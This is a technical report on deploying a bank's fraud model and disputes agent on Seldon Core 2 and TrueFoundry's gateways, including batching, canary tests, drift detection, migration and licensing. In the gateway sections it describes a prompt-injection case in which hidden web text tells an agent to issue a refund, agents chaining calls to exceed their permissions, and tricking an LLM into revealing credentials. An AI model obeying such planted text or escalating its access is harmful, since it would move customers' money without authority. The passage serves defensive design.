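The example also assumes that a batch of 20 takes no longer than a single request. Seldon notes that this kind of benefit holds only up to a certain batch size, which depends on the model and the hardware. If the batch took 20 milliseconds, the worker would be fully busy again. At night, with ten payments a second, most requests would wait the full 20 milliseconds and then go to the model alone. *Serverless inferencing on Kubernetes* (2020) reports this problem from early users of KFServing, a similar open-source system, whose response times jumped when traffic fell below the batch size. The bank would therefore need to test its settings with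 both quiet and busy traffic.

### How fast MLServer is

The best independent evidence on MLServer's speed is unflattering but of limited use to the bank. De Rosa, Bromberg and colleagues (2024), in *On the Cost of Model-Serving Frameworks*, compared MLServer 1.5.0 with four other open-source programs on a machine with 40 processors and 128 GB of memory. They used neural networks for four tasks, each with small, medium and large inputs: detecting malware, forecasting Bitcoin's price, classifying images and judging whether a film review was positive.

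TensorFlow Serving was the fastest in all four tasks, with TorchServe second. Both specialise in deep learning, whereas MLServer, MLflow and BentoML handle many kinds of model. In the Bitcoin task, the lowest response times averaged 4 milliseconds for the two specialised programs and 86 for the three general ones. For images, the averages were 143 and 479 milliseconds. The text gives only combined averages for the general programs, so these figures don't show how MLServer compares with MLflow and BentoML.

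The load is also uncertain. De Rosa and colleagues say they sent 200 requests a second for one minute, which would be 12,000 requests per run, but they report averages from about 2,500 to 545,000 requests per run, depending on the task and the type of program. Their load generator probably sent new requests as fast as the servers could answer, in which case the response times include time spent in a queue. Response times would be lower on servers with spare capacity.

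All four models were TensorFlow models, which favours TensorFlow Serving. It was the fastest option in the test, but the bank may not be able to use it, because it can't run the XGBoost and scikit-learn models that many fraud teams use. MLServer can. The speed gap also mattered much less in a second test, in which De Rosa and colleagues timed three of the tasks from raw input to readable answer. Preparing the data took up much of that time, and the programs performed about the same, except that MLServer was very slow with the largest image. That shouldn't affect card payments, since each is only a few numbers.

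### A canary rollout

Suppose the bank has retrained its fraud model and wants to try version 8 on a tenth of its payments. It creates an Experiment with two candidates, version 7 with a weight of 90 and version 8 with a weight of 10. It names version 7 as the default, so Core 2 splits the traffic at the address the payment system already uses. Seldon's *Experiments* describes this set-up and a *mirror* option for the more cautious test on copied traffic.

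Core 2 divides the requests at random, so the shares are approximate. In Seldon's *Local experiments*, a 50/50 split of 50 requests came out as 27 and 23. The randomness could also confuse customers. If version 8 declines a customer's payment, the customer might try again a minute later, get version 7 and succeed. To prevent this, Core 2 returns each answer with a label identifying the route the request took. If the payment system stores the label and sends it with the customer's next request, Core 2 will use the same version again.

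At 1,000 payments a second, version 8 gets about 100. Version 7 flags 2.0% of payments as suspicious, and the bank wants to know whether version 8 flags 2.2%, which would mean a tenth more customers with a problem at the till. A common rule of thumb gives the number of requests that each version needs:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current share and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With p = 0.02 and d = 0.002, n is 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.000004, or 78,400. Version 8 reaches that number in about 13 minutes. By then it would have flagged around 1,725 payments at a rate of 2.2%, compared with 1,568 at 2%.

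The 16 comes from the random variation in the two shares. If each version gets n requests, the difference between their shares has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives roughly 16p(1 − p)/d², where the 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded. Because d is squared, a difference half as large takes four times as many requests to detect, so detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% would take about 52 minutes.

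The rule assumes that both versions get the same amount of traffic. Version 7 gets nine times as much, so the bank knows version 7's share more precisely, and about 43,600 requests to version 8 would be enough. That takes just over 7 minutes. But the calculation works only if the bank decides in advance when to look. Staff who check every minute and stop at the first significant result will have a false alarm rate far above 5%.

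Thirteen minutes is enough to catch a model that declines too many people, but not to show that version 8 is better. A higher share of flagged payments might mean that the model is catching more fraud or bothering more honest customers. The bank often doesn't find out which until weeks later, when customers dispute payments. A test on a Tuesday morning is also a poor guide to how the model will perform on a Saturday night. A cautious bank would therefore keep the split running for days or weeks.

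Core 2 does not make the decision for the bank. An Experiment specifies the candidates, the default and the mirror, but has no field for a pass mark, so the bank's staff or a separate tool must change the weights. In 2022, Akoush and colleagues noted that tools that automatically roll out single models were already on the market, and called for extending the technique to whole pipelines.

### Drift tests and explanations

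A model that passes its canary test can still become outdated. Seldon's Alibi Detect checks for this by comparing recent data with a reference sample, usually from the training data. One of its methods is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which examines one input variable at a time. For payment amounts, it calculates the share of payments at or below each amount in both samples, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 60% of the training payments were £30 or less, compared with 48% of this week's. If the gap is smaller at every other amount, the test's result is 0.12.

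Alibi Detect then checks whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 payments in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.12 counts as drift. A model with 20 inputs needs a stricter limit, because testing 20 unrelated inputs at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the limit to about 0.08, so the change in payment amounts would still count as drift.

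In Core 2, a detector can run on a pipeline branch that doesn't lead to the caller, so the payment doesn't have to wait for it. The hard part is deciding whether an alarm calls for action. With a million payments in each sample, a gap of just 0.002 counts as drift, though it would rarely matter to the fraud model. Customers also spend differently before Christmas, which is a kind of drift but no reason to retrain. Akoush and colleagues point to *context-aware* drift detection, which uses other information to judge a change. Given the date, for example, it could compare this December with earlier ones.

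The test will also miss some changes. Because it checks each input separately, it can't detect a new combination of familiar values, such as large payments moving from the afternoon to the night while small ones move the other way. It also can't detect fraudsters who have learned to imitate ordinary customers, since the payments look the same and only the correct answer has changed. To find out whether the model has become less accurate, the bank still needs to know which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

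Alibi Explain helps explain why the model gave a particular answer. One of its methods, *anchors*, looks for a short rule that is enough to determine the model's decision. Suppose the bank declined a payment with a score of 0.93. The method might find the rule "the merchant is abroad and the card was last used less than five minutes ago". To test it, the program keeps those two facts fixed, replaces the other inputs with values from other payments, and runs the fraud model on each altered payment. If the model would decline at least 95% of them, the rule qualifies as an anchor. If not, the program adds another condition and repeats the test.

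One explanation can take hundreds or thousands of calls to the model, so the bank would probably use explanations for complaints and audits rather than for every payment. The program also reports how many payments the rule covers, because a rule that applies to one payment in a thousand is weak evidence of how the model generally behaves.

An anchor describes the model, not the customer, so it can't show that the payment was fraudulent or that foreign merchants cause fraud. If the model learned a prejudice from its training data, the anchor will present that prejudice as a rule. Some of the altered payments may also be unrealistic, such as a £4,000 purchase at a car park, but the model's predictions for them still count towards the 95%. Several rules can qualify as anchors for the same payment, so a customer who asks why the bank declined it may get only one of several equally good explanations.

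## How TrueFoundry's software deploys and governs AI

TrueFoundry has three main products. AI Deploy runs the bank's models and agents, the AI Gateway handles calls to LLMs, and the Agent Gateway controls which people and other agents can use an agent. Tool calls go through the MCP Gateway, which TrueFoundry presents sometimes as part of the AI Gateway and sometimes as part of the Agent Gateway. Nearly all the public information about how these products work comes from TrueFoundry, which makes more cautious claims in its technical documentation than in its announcements.

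### From code to a running service

AI Deploy starts with a container image. For the fraud model, a data scientist would write a short program that loads the model's file and answers requests. TrueFoundry can build the image from the bank's code or use one the bank has already built. In either case, the bank must connect a registry, where it stores its images. The data scientist then specifies the memory, processors and number of copies, and AI Deploy runs the program as a *service*, which TrueFoundry's *Introduction* defines as a continuously running application. The disputes agent can also run as a service, since it too is a program in a container.

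Open-source programs handle most of the remaining steps, according to TrueFoundry's *Compute Plane Architecture*. Argo CD installs the service on the cluster, Prometheus collects measurements, and KEDA adds and removes copies. Argo Rollouts carries out canary rollouts, and Istio brings in traffic from outside the cluster. A bank with strong Kubernetes engineers could assemble the same programs itself. TrueFoundry would give it one screen and one set of permissions for all of them, so that a data scientist could release a model without learning each program.

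A service has one copy by default. TrueFoundry's *Autoscaling Overview* recommends at least two or three in production, because a single copy takes the whole service down when it fails. The bank can fix the number or let it follow the traffic. Kubernetes normally calculates it with this formula and rounds up:

copies needed = current copies × load per copy / target load per copy

If ten copies of the fraud model each receive 150 payments a second and the target is 100, the service needs 15 copies. Scaling this way works better for gradual rises in traffic than for sudden ones, because each new copy has to start and load its model. If no existing machine has room, the cluster must first add a machine, which can take minutes. The bank can schedule extra copies for peaks it can predict. TrueFoundry's *Scaling and Autoscaling* includes a sample that does this from nine in the morning to nine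 at night on weekdays.

A service on AI Deploy is a whole program, whereas Seldon's Core 2 manages each model separately and can place it on a shared server. To run a hundred fraud models on a few shared servers with AI Deploy, the bank's engineers have to write a program that can serve many models or package an existing one, such as Triton.

### What leaves the bank's network

TrueFoundry doesn't provide clusters of its own for AI Deploy, so payments, scores and the model's file can stay on machines the bank controls. The bank can host the control plane itself or have TrueFoundry host it.

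A small program on the cluster connects the cluster to the control plane. TrueFoundry calls this program the TFY Agent, but like Seldon's server agent it doesn't use an LLM, so "connector" is a clearer name. According to TrueFoundry's *TFY Agent*, the connector opens the connection from inside the cluster, so the bank doesn't have to allow incoming connections. One part of the connector reports which machines and programs are running, and the other lets the control plane create and change services.

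By default, the connector gives the control plane complete access to the cluster, so an intruder who took over the control plane could delete the fraud model. When TrueFoundry announced the Seldon deal, it wrote that both firms' products give a team its own area of the cluster "instead of asking for cluster-wide admin". That may be true of the team's permissions, but the connector's default permissions are much wider. The bank can limit the damage by listing the areas, called namespaces, that the connector may change. The bank's own staff must then create any new namespaces, because the control plane no longer can.

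TrueFoundry receives some information even if the bank hosts the control plane, because TrueFoundry runs the login and licensing server. According to TrueFoundry's *Gateway Plane Architecture*, this server receives only the email addresses of employees who log in and the number of requests that pass through the gateway. If TrueFoundry hosts the control plane, it also receives the cluster's status reports and probably the records of the agent's LLM calls, which contain customers' complaints.

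As with Core 2, the fraud model should keep running if the control plane fails, though engineers couldn't release a new version through TrueFoundry until the control plane was working again.

### One LLM call through the AI Gateway

The disputes agent sends the gateway a request in the format used by OpenAI, an LLM provider, along with a signed credential that identifies the caller. The gateway checks the signature with stored keys, then looks in its memory for a rule that lets this caller use this model. These checks are fast mainly because the gateway doesn't contact any other system to make them.

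To enforce rate limits, the gateway counts calls in five-second blocks and adds up the last twelve to get the total for the past minute. If the bank allows 60 calls a minute and the agent makes all 60 in ten seconds, it has to wait about 50 seconds for the first block to drop out of the count. TrueFoundry also offers hourly and daily limits, and limits on tokens and tool calls.

TrueFoundry's *Budget Limiting V2* describes spending limits for particular users, agents or models, which either block further calls or only give a warning. After each call, the gateway reports the cost to the control plane, which updates the total and sends it to every copy of the gateway. Each copy therefore checks a slightly old total, so the limits are probably inexact. If the bank's agents spend £2 a second and the total is ten seconds old, they can overshoot the limit by about £20. That hardly matters for a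 monthly budget of £50,000, but a limit of a few pounds on a badly written agent might not hold.

The gateway can also inspect the text, using checks that TrueFoundry calls *guardrails*. It first runs the checks that rewrite text, for example by replacing a card number with a placeholder. Checks that only accept or reject the text run while the LLM is working on the request, and the gateway cancels the request if one fails. This saves time, but the provider receives the text even if a check fails, so the bank needs a rewriting check to keep card numbers from reaching the provider.

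By default, these checks ignore the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the LLM. That is reasonable when the instructions are fixed, but if the disputes agent added the customer's message to them, the message would not be checked. Three of TrueFoundry's built-in checks work only when TrueFoundry hosts the gateway, so a bank that hosts its own would need replacements from another company.

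TrueFoundry lets the bank define a *virtual model*, a single name that stands for several LLMs. The agent calls that name, so engineers can change providers without changing the agent. According to TrueFoundry, the gateway can divide calls among the models in fixed shares, choose the one that has recently been fastest, or use them in order of priority. It then translates the request into the chosen provider's format and sends it.

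When the answer arrives, another set of checks can remove passwords from it or reject it. The bank still pays for a rejected answer, because the LLM has already produced it. These checks need the complete answer, so the gateway skips them when an application uses *streaming*, which sends text piece by piece as the LLM generates it. Chat applications often use streaming, and a developer who copied that setting into the disputes agent would turn off the output checks, perhaps without noticing. TrueFoundry's *Guardrails for Agents* recommends turning streaming off for any step that leads to a tool call.

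The bank must also decide what happens when a check breaks, for example because its provider has an outage. The strictest setting blocks the call. A middle setting blocks calls that fail a check but lets calls through if the check isn't working, and an audit setting only records the results. The strictest setting makes sense before a refund, but the middle one is probably enough for a draft reply that an employee will read anyway.

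False alarms are more of a problem for agents than for chatbots, because one wrongly blocked call can stop a whole task. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, an agent that makes 12 calls has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹²). TrueFoundry recommends running new checks in audit mode and reviewing a week of results before letting the checks block anything.

Finally, the gateway puts a record of the request and the answer in a queue, and the control plane moves it from there to a database. The gateway doesn't wait for this, and TrueFoundry says it never fails a request because the queue is down. That helps customers, but it could presumably leave auditors without a record of calls the agent made during an outage.

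### When an LLM provider fails

If a provider returns an error, the gateway can retry the call or switch to another model. By default, it doesn't retry, but if the bank has listed another model, it switches after any of eight error codes. These include 429 (too many requests), 503 (service unavailable) and 401, which usually means the provider has rejected the bank's credential. Switching keeps the agent working, but it can hide an expired credential until somebody notices that every call is going to the backup.

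A slow provider is harder to handle because it may not return an error. When the bank ranks its models by priority, it can set limits on how long each model takes to produce its first token and each later token. The gateway stops using a model that breaks a limit over a three-minute period, so customers may get slow answers for a few minutes first. TrueFoundry's *LLM failover load balancing provider outages* also describes a *circuit breaker*. After a series of errors from one provider, the gateway sends calls straight to the next provider instead of waiting for each call to fail.

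In January 2026, TrueFoundry packaged its tools for switching models and regions as TrueFailover. TrueFoundry's *Introducing TrueFailover* describes it as an add-on to the AI Gateway that also reuses stored answers and limits traffic during surges. Customers couldn't use it immediately because the early-access programme hadn't opened.

The main evidence for its value is an anecdote from the seller. In VentureBeat's *TrueFoundry launches TrueFailover to automatically reroute enterprise AI*, Bajaj described a pharmacy company that relied on OpenAI when it had an outage in December. He said the company switched providers "within minutes of detecting the outage", which would otherwise have taken hours. That is a big improvement, but minutes is slow for an automatic system, so an employee may have made the switch by hand.

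The disputes agent may also interpret the same instructions differently on a backup LLM and issue refunds more readily. The bank should test the agent on every model in its list before relying on any of them as a backup.

### Speed and capacity

TrueFoundry says the gateway adds 3 to 4 milliseconds to each call, which matches the company's own test in *Load Testing the Gateway*. The test ran the gateway on one virtual processor with 1 GB of memory. Calls made directly to OpenAI took a median of 73 milliseconds. Calls through the gateway took 76 milliseconds at up to 200 requests a second and 77 at 300. A rival gateway that TrueFoundry didn't name took 88 milliseconds at 10 requests a second and couldn't handle 200.

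An LLM rarely produces a useful answer in 73 milliseconds, so the test probably used very short answers. That shouldn't affect the added delay much. Using medians is a bigger weakness, because they don't show how slow the slowest calls are, which are the ones users complain about.

TrueFoundry's *Gateway Architecture* reports less flattering delays of 7 milliseconds at about 200 requests a second, and 12 milliseconds at about 350 if the gateway keeps a complete trace of every request. A bank that buys the gateway partly for the records it keeps should plan for the 12-millisecond delay. No independent measurement seems to be available, so the bank should also run its own test.

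Even the higher figure adds little delay for an agent. Twelve LLM calls in a row add 48 milliseconds at 4 milliseconds each, or 144 at 12. If each LLM call takes a second, 144 milliseconds is 1.2% of the total. Content checks could easily add more, because any check that rewrites the text has to finish before the LLM can start.

By TrueFoundry's figures, one processor can handle about 350 requests a second, so the bank would need 15 processors to handle 5,000 (5,000 ÷ 350 = 14.3). But at 350 a second, a processor is fully busy and calls begin to slow down. TrueFoundry also gives a benchmark of 250 requests a second for one copy of the gateway on one processor. At that rate, the bank would need 20 processors, which is a safer number to plan for.

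TrueFoundry reports a trillion tokens a day, or about 11.6 million a second. This figure is poor evidence of the gateway's technical capacity, which depends more on the number of requests. If an average request involves 2,000 tokens, that rate is about 5,800 requests a second, which 24 processors could handle at 250 requests a second each.

How TrueFoundry calculates the total is also unclear. If its licensing server receives only the number of requests from customers who host their own control plane, TrueFoundry can't count those customers' tokens directly. The total must then exclude them, rely on what they report, or include an estimate.

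### Tool calls through MCP

The disputes agent's tools are on *MCP servers*, programs that list the tools they offer and carry out calls to them. One server might look up transactions and issue refunds. With the MCP Gateway, the agent needs only one credential, and the gateway can supply the credentials for the individual servers. Otherwise, the agent would have to connect to each server separately and would need a credential for each.

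Suppose the agent calls the refund tool to refund £84. The gateway identifies the caller and checks whether that caller may use this server. It can then check the details of the call and, for example, reject any refund above £100 before the tool runs. If the call passes, the gateway adds the credential the payments system requires and forwards the call. It can also remove personal data from the result before the LLM receives it.

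TrueFoundry's *MCP Gateway Auth Security* explains that the type of credential affects what the payments system can record. With a shared credential, the payments system records every refund under the same name, and only the gateway's log identifies the person behind each one. Individual credentials let the payments system record each employee's actions and apply that employee's own limits.

But an agent working alone can't obtain an individual credential for a service that requires a person to sign in and approve access. TrueFoundry's *Agent Registry* warns that calls to such a service fail even when the agent has permission to use it. The bank would have to use a credential for the whole application, if the service offers one.

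To let the agent read transactions but not issue refunds, the bank can create a *virtual MCP server* that contains only the lookup tools and give the agent access to it. Customers can't yet choose the tools for each agent directly, but TrueFoundry plans to offer this.

### Handoffs between agents

The Agent Gateway adds a registry of agents, an identity for each agent, and rules about who may use it. Without these, an agent would typically use an employee's credential or a shared account, and an auditor might be unable to tell whether the employee or the agent had made a call. The bank can register agents built with any framework. The gateway can check every incoming request to an agent that has its own web address. If an agent is part of another company's product and has no address, the gateway can govern only the calls that the agent sends through the gateway.

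Suppose an employee called Priya asks the disputes agent to investigate a payment, and it needs help from another agent that researches merchants. Adapted from an example by TrueFoundry, the sequence is:

1. Priya's request reaches the gateway with her credential. The gateway checks that she may use the disputes agent and forwards the request.
2. The disputes agent asks the gateway for the merchant agent, sending both Priya's credential and its own. The gateway checks that the disputes agent may call the merchant agent and may act for Priya.
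3. The merchant agent requests a lookup tool, sending Priya's credential and its own. The gateway checks that the merchant agent may use the tool and may act for Priya.
4. The tool's result goes back to the merchant agent, and the disputes agent uses its findings to answer Priya.

Many agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard in which each agent publishes a machine-readable description of itself. The gateway supports A2A and can forward other web requests unchanged.

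Each agent needs its own permissions, so the merchant agent can't read customers' accounts just because the disputes agent can. But if the disputes agent may call a refunds agent, it can get refunds that it isn't allowed to issue itself. Both the call to the refunds agent and that agent's call to the payments system would pass the gateway's checks. The credentials in the second call identify Priya and the refunds agent, but not the disputes agent that started the chain.

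TrueFoundry's *The Agent Governance Blueprint* describes a better arrangement, in which the gateway issues a new credential at each step. This credential would list every agent in the chain and permit only what the next step needs. TrueFoundry has not released this yet, and several other parts of the plan are also unfinished:

| Function | Available now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | A list of the agents that the bank has registered | A search for unregistered agents |
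| Identity | A credential for each agent, in beta | New credentials that list the whole chain |
| Access to tools | Virtual servers with selected tools | Tool limits for each agent |
| Content checks | LLM calls and tool calls | Messages to and from an agent |
| Stopping an agent | Removing its permissions or deleting it | One-click suspension that keeps its history |

In May, Jain said companies could apply content checks to every registered agent, but the gateway doesn't currently inspect what one agent sends to another. If the merchant agent also makes its LLM and tool calls outside the gateway, no TrueFoundry check examines any of its text. The Agent Gateway mainly adds identity, permissions and records.

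The setting that lets the bank's employees use an agent also lets the agent act for them. By default it covers everyone in the company, but TrueFoundry recommends limiting it to the teams that need the agent. TrueFoundry also warns developers to keep an agent's credential where the LLM can't read it, because someone could trick the LLM into revealing the credential and then impersonate the agent.

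### The limits of a gateway

A gateway governs only the traffic that passes through it. A developer at the bank could buy access to an LLM with a company credit card and build an agent that never uses the gateway. When the Agent Gateway launched, Bajaj said that most large companies have "a shadow army of AI agents". TrueFoundry's registry can't be guaranteed to include agents that avoid the gateway, and it doesn't seem to include all those that use it yet, although TrueFoundry calls it "complete by construction" because the gateways reject callers without a registered identity. A planned feature would detect agents that use an employee's credential or a shared account, and let the bank block them. In the meantime, the bank can keep its LLM providers' keys in the gateway and use its firewall to block direct connections to the providers.

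Even a complete log can't prove that an action was right. Suppose a merchant's website contains hidden text telling any AI that reads it to issue a full refund, and the LLM follows it. The log would show an agent with the right permission using the right tool for a plausible amount. TrueFoundry cites a 2025 incident of this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, in which Comet, an AI web browser, followed instructions hidden on a web page. The gateway can check tool results for such instructions before the results reach an LLM, but no check catches all of them. TrueFoundry accepts that some risk from the model's behaviour remains and also recommends human review. For example, the bank could require an employee to approve refunds above a small amount.

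Sending every agent's calls through one gateway also means a single failure could stop them all. To reduce this risk, the bank can run several copies of the gateway in different regions. Each copy keeps the current rules in memory, so it can keep working when the control plane is down. But a copy that restarts during a complete outage of the control plane can't get the rules and won't start, which is why TrueFoundry recommends having several. Extra copies don't protect against a mistake in the rules, because the control plane sends the same rules to every copy.

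The copies that keep working during an outage use the old rules. If the bank removes an agent's permissions while the control plane is down, the agent still has access until the connection returns. Normally, the change takes effect immediately. The control plane also resends all the rules every ten minutes in case a copy has missed an update.

The gateway makes the bank's agents more reliable only if it fails less often than a single LLM provider. Suppose one provider is down 0.5% of the time, or about 3.7 hours a month. If the bank adds a second provider that fails as often but independently, both will be down together for only about a minute a month. If the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, the agents lose about 45 minutes a month in total, nearly all of it because of the gateway, but this is still much less than the 3.7 hours they would lose with one provider and no gateway.

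## What existing Seldon users can keep, move or maintain

TrueFoundry's promises to Seldon's customers are hard to reconcile. Its press release said customers could add agents "without replacing their existing infrastructure". A month later, Bajaj told them their models would run on AI Deploy, which means replacing at least some of the software that serves those models today.

TrueFoundry's technical post is unclear about whether AI Deploy would manage Core 2 or replace it. The post lists Core 2 pipelines among the things that run on "TrueFoundry Deploy, with Seldon's serving", which suggests that Core 2 would stay on the cluster under AI Deploy's management. But it also says the pipelines "map onto Deploy's own primitives rather than being rewritten". These primitives, or basic building blocks, are presumably AI Deploy's services and jobs, so AI Deploy seems to replace Core 2. Replacement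 is more likely, because Bajaj wrote of Seldon's customers adopting "the TrueFoundry platform for your AI workloads".

In that case, the bank would keep its machines, network, storage and Kubernetes staff. It would lose Core 2's scheduler, its server agents, its Envoy routing and the three programs that move data through Kafka. Together, these make up nearly everything between the payment system and the fraud model. The change could take months even if the bank bought no new machines.

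Bajaj also promised customers "continuity of support today as you adopt" the new platform on their own timeline, but he didn't say how long TrueFoundry would support those who stay on Core 2. His post refers readers to the technical post for the "migration path", but that post describes it in one short paragraph, with no list of equivalents, conversion tool or worked example.

### What carries over

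How much work a move involves depends mostly on which parts of Seldon's software the bank uses.

| Part | What the bank keeps | What it has to change or ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | The files | Little, if the new server has the same library versions |
| V2 requests | The format of requests and answers | The address and credentials, and any older formats |
| MLServer | The program and its settings files | How copies start, scale and receive requests |
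| Kafka pipelines | The Kafka cluster and its stored messages | The steps, joins and triggers, for which TrueFoundry's posts give no equivalents |
| Experiments | The planned traffic shares | The rollout rules, the mirror option and the labels that keep a customer on one version |
| Drift detectors | The saved detectors and their limits | The supply of live data, and possibly the licence |
| Monitoring | Old measurements, if the bank exports them | Dashboards and alerts |

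Model files are easy to move. Seldon's *MLServer* lists support for models from scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, Spark MLlib, MLflow and Hugging Face, and none of those files depends on Core 2. But a file saved in one version of scikit-learn may not load in another, or may give slightly different scores. The bank should therefore use its current library versions in the new container and leave any upgrade for later.

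TrueFoundry's claim that V2 models "stay portable" is true only if the new server also uses V2. TrueFoundry lists FastAPI, Triton and vLLM as examples of what AI Deploy can run. Triton supports V2. FastAPI is a general toolkit for web services, so the bank would have to write the V2 part itself, and vLLM is for LLMs. MLServer isn't listed, but AI Deploy can run almost any program in a container, so it should be able to run MLServer.

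Some Core 1 customers may not use V2, because Core 1 also accepts an older format of its own and one from TensorFlow. Seldon has deprecated both, meaning users should stop relying on them. Seldon's *Release Notes* for its commercial Enterprise Platform also encourage Core 1 users to adopt V2. A bank that still uses either format would have to change its payment system or put a translator in front of the new server.

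MLServer's settings, including those for adaptive batching, can move with it. Overcommit can't, because it depends on Core 2's server agent. Without overcommit, the bank with a hundred fraud models would need four servers instead of three. It would also need another way to send each request to the server that holds the right model, a job the scheduler and Envoy do now.

Pipelines are the hardest part to move. For the fraud pipeline, a short program on AI Deploy could call the currency conversion and then the fraud model, return the score, and send a copy of the data to the drift detector in the background. Core 1's orchestrator worked this way, and it would probably be faster than six writes to Kafka. But the bank would lose its record of every step unless the program also saved one. Joins would take more work. If a step waits up to 50 milliseconds for two inputs, somebody has to write the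 timer and decide what happens to an input that arrives late. Users could avoid this rewriting only if TrueFoundry built a converter or kept Core 2's pipeline programs running, and TrueFoundry mentions neither option in its two posts.

A 90/10 experiment is easier to translate because AI Deploy's canary tool, Argo Rollouts, also splits traffic by percentage. But Argo Rollouts is meant for replacing an old version with a new one, so it fits less well if the bank wants to compare two models for months.

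Drift detectors are easy to move. In Seldon's *alibi detect*, one command saves a detector to a folder and another loads it. MLServer can also load the folder, using a settings file like the example on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The bank would still have to rebuild the pipeline branch that supplies the detector with payments.

A move could break monitoring without anyone noticing. The new system will probably give its measurements different names, so an alert meant to go off when errors exceed 1% may receive no data and never go off. The bank should set up alerts for missing data before it moves any traffic. Customers of Core+ and Enterprise Platform have more to replace, because Seldon sells those products partly for their controls over risk and releases, and Enterprise Platform also includes auditing.

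### Moving the fraud pipeline

Moving a model to a new platform is easier to check than releasing a new model. The same file should give the same score on both platforms, so the bank can compare scores payment by payment. With a new model, it can only compare overall rates and wait for customers' disputes. To keep this advantage, the bank should either pause retraining during the move or release each new version on both platforms.

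The bank's engineers would build the new services on AI Deploy and first replay old payments through them. If the bank has kept the messages in Kafka, it already has the inputs and Core 2's scores. The conversion step must use the exchange rates from the day of each payment, or the two systems' results will differ for every foreign purchase. Scores may still differ in the last decimal places, but this matters only when it changes a decision. A rise from 0.8999999 to 0.9000001 would turn a request for confirmation into a declined payment, so the engineers should count changed decisions as well as changed scores.

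The bank then runs both platforms in parallel. The payment system sends every payment to both but acts only on Core 2's score, without waiting for the other platform. At 1,000 payments a second, one hour gives 3.6 million comparisons. If none shows a changed decision, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of changes is below 3 in 3.6 million, or one in 1.2 million. This is because, at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no changes in n payments is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

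That applies only to the kinds of payment that arrived in that hour, so the test, like a canary rollout, should last at least a week and preferably include the end of a month. The engineers should also compare the slowest 1% of responses, because an average may not show delays long enough to make card terminals time out.

If Core 2 needs ten copies of the fraud model, the bank will need about twenty during this period. Both platforms can share a cluster, but a Core 1 user has to check the KEDA version. AI Deploy scales services with KEDA, and a cluster can normally have only one KEDA installation. Core 1.19.0 uses KEDA 2.17.3, and Seldon warns that it may behave differently with an older version. The bank would have to find a version that suits both platforms, or put AI Deploy on a separate cluster.

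Once the scores match, the bank can act on AI Deploy's scores for 1% of payments, then 10%, 50% and all of them. The payment system, or a proxy in front of both platforms, should make this split, because Core 2's experiments only divide traffic between models that Core 2 runs. Choosing the 1% by card number rather than at random keeps a customer who retries a payment on the same platform. Both platforms should still receive every payment, so that each drift detector gets all the data and Core 2 is ready to take over again.

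The bank can then switch back by changing a single setting in the payment system, and it should practise this before it needs to. It should keep Core 2 at full size for several weeks after the last payment has moved. Losing the licence is a more serious risk than removing the old machines early to save money, because Seldon's standard commercial agreement requires the customer to uninstall the software when the agreement ends. If the licence runs out in March and the bank plans to finish in February, a two-month delay would leave it with no legal way back, so it should renew first.

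The bank needs some of the old system for longer than that. The disputes agent must be able to find scores from both platforms. To explain an old decision, the bank also needs the version of the model that made it.

### Which versions are free to use

If the bank keeps using Seldon's software, what it may run depends on the licence. Until 22 January 2024, Seldon published MLServer, Core and the Alibi libraries under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. From that day, it released new versions of Core and Alibi under the Business Source License (BSL). Seldon (2024) said that the value of these projects was "no longer commensurate with the licensing and pricing model", and that it wanted to reduce "the threat of others benefitting from our efforts".

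Under the BSL, anyone can read, copy and change the code, but only non-production use is free. Seldon's *License* for Core 1 makes an exception for non-profit educational institutions, as long as they don't sell the software or anything that includes it. Each version's license changes to Apache 2.0 four years after that version's release.

| Software | Versions under Apache 2.0 | First version under the BSL | When BSL versions become Apache 2.0 |
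|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | Up to 1.17.1 | 1.18 | 1.18.0 on 22 January 2028; 1.19.0 in January 2030 |
| Core 2 | Before 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8.0 on 28 February 2028; 2.10.2 on 18 December 2029 |
| Alibi Detect | Before 0.11.5 | 0.11.5 | 0.13.0 on 11 December 2029 |
| Alibi Explain | Before 0.9.5 | 0.9.5 | Four years after each release |
| MLServer | All | None | Not applicable |

Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* identifies the first BSL versions, and the conversion dates are four years after each release. piwheels' *seldon-core*, a package listing, dates Core 1.18.0 to the day of the licence change. Seldon (2024) dates Core 2.8.0 to 28 February 2024.

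Seldon counts a model as in production if it is anywhere other than a development, testing or staging environment. So the bank can test a new drift detector on last month's payments for free. But if it sends a copy of live payments to a new model, it probably needs a licence, even if no customer sees the result, because that model is running in the live system.

Anyone using Core 1.17.1 can continue to do so without paying, because Seldon can't withdraw the permission granted by Apache 2.0. The announcement applies the BSL only to future releases. The FAQs include a question about software licensed before the change, but the answer is only "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

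MLServer is free, but its optional add-on for drift detection relies on Alibi Detect, and recent versions of that library need a paid licence in production, which even a careful user could miss. A company could also easily stop upgrading Alibi Detect at 0.11.5 in the belief that it was the last free version, when that was the release before. According to pepy.tech's *alibi-detect*, 0.11.5 accounted for 46% of downloads in the three months to late August 2026, more than any other version. The count includes universities and automated tests, so it doesn't show how many companies have made that mistake.

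Open Source For You's *TrueFoundry Acquires Open Source AI Pioneer Seldon* calls Seldon Core an "open-source platform", and TrueFoundry's press release calls it Seldon's "open-source core". This is wrong for current versions, whose licence states that it "is not an Open Source license". Seldon stopped using the term for Core and Alibi in 2024, preferring "source-available". The description is right for MLServer and for versions of Core from before the licence change. The difference matters to a customer who dislikes the sale, because it can't cancel its contract and go on running the newest version of Core, as it could if Core were still open source.

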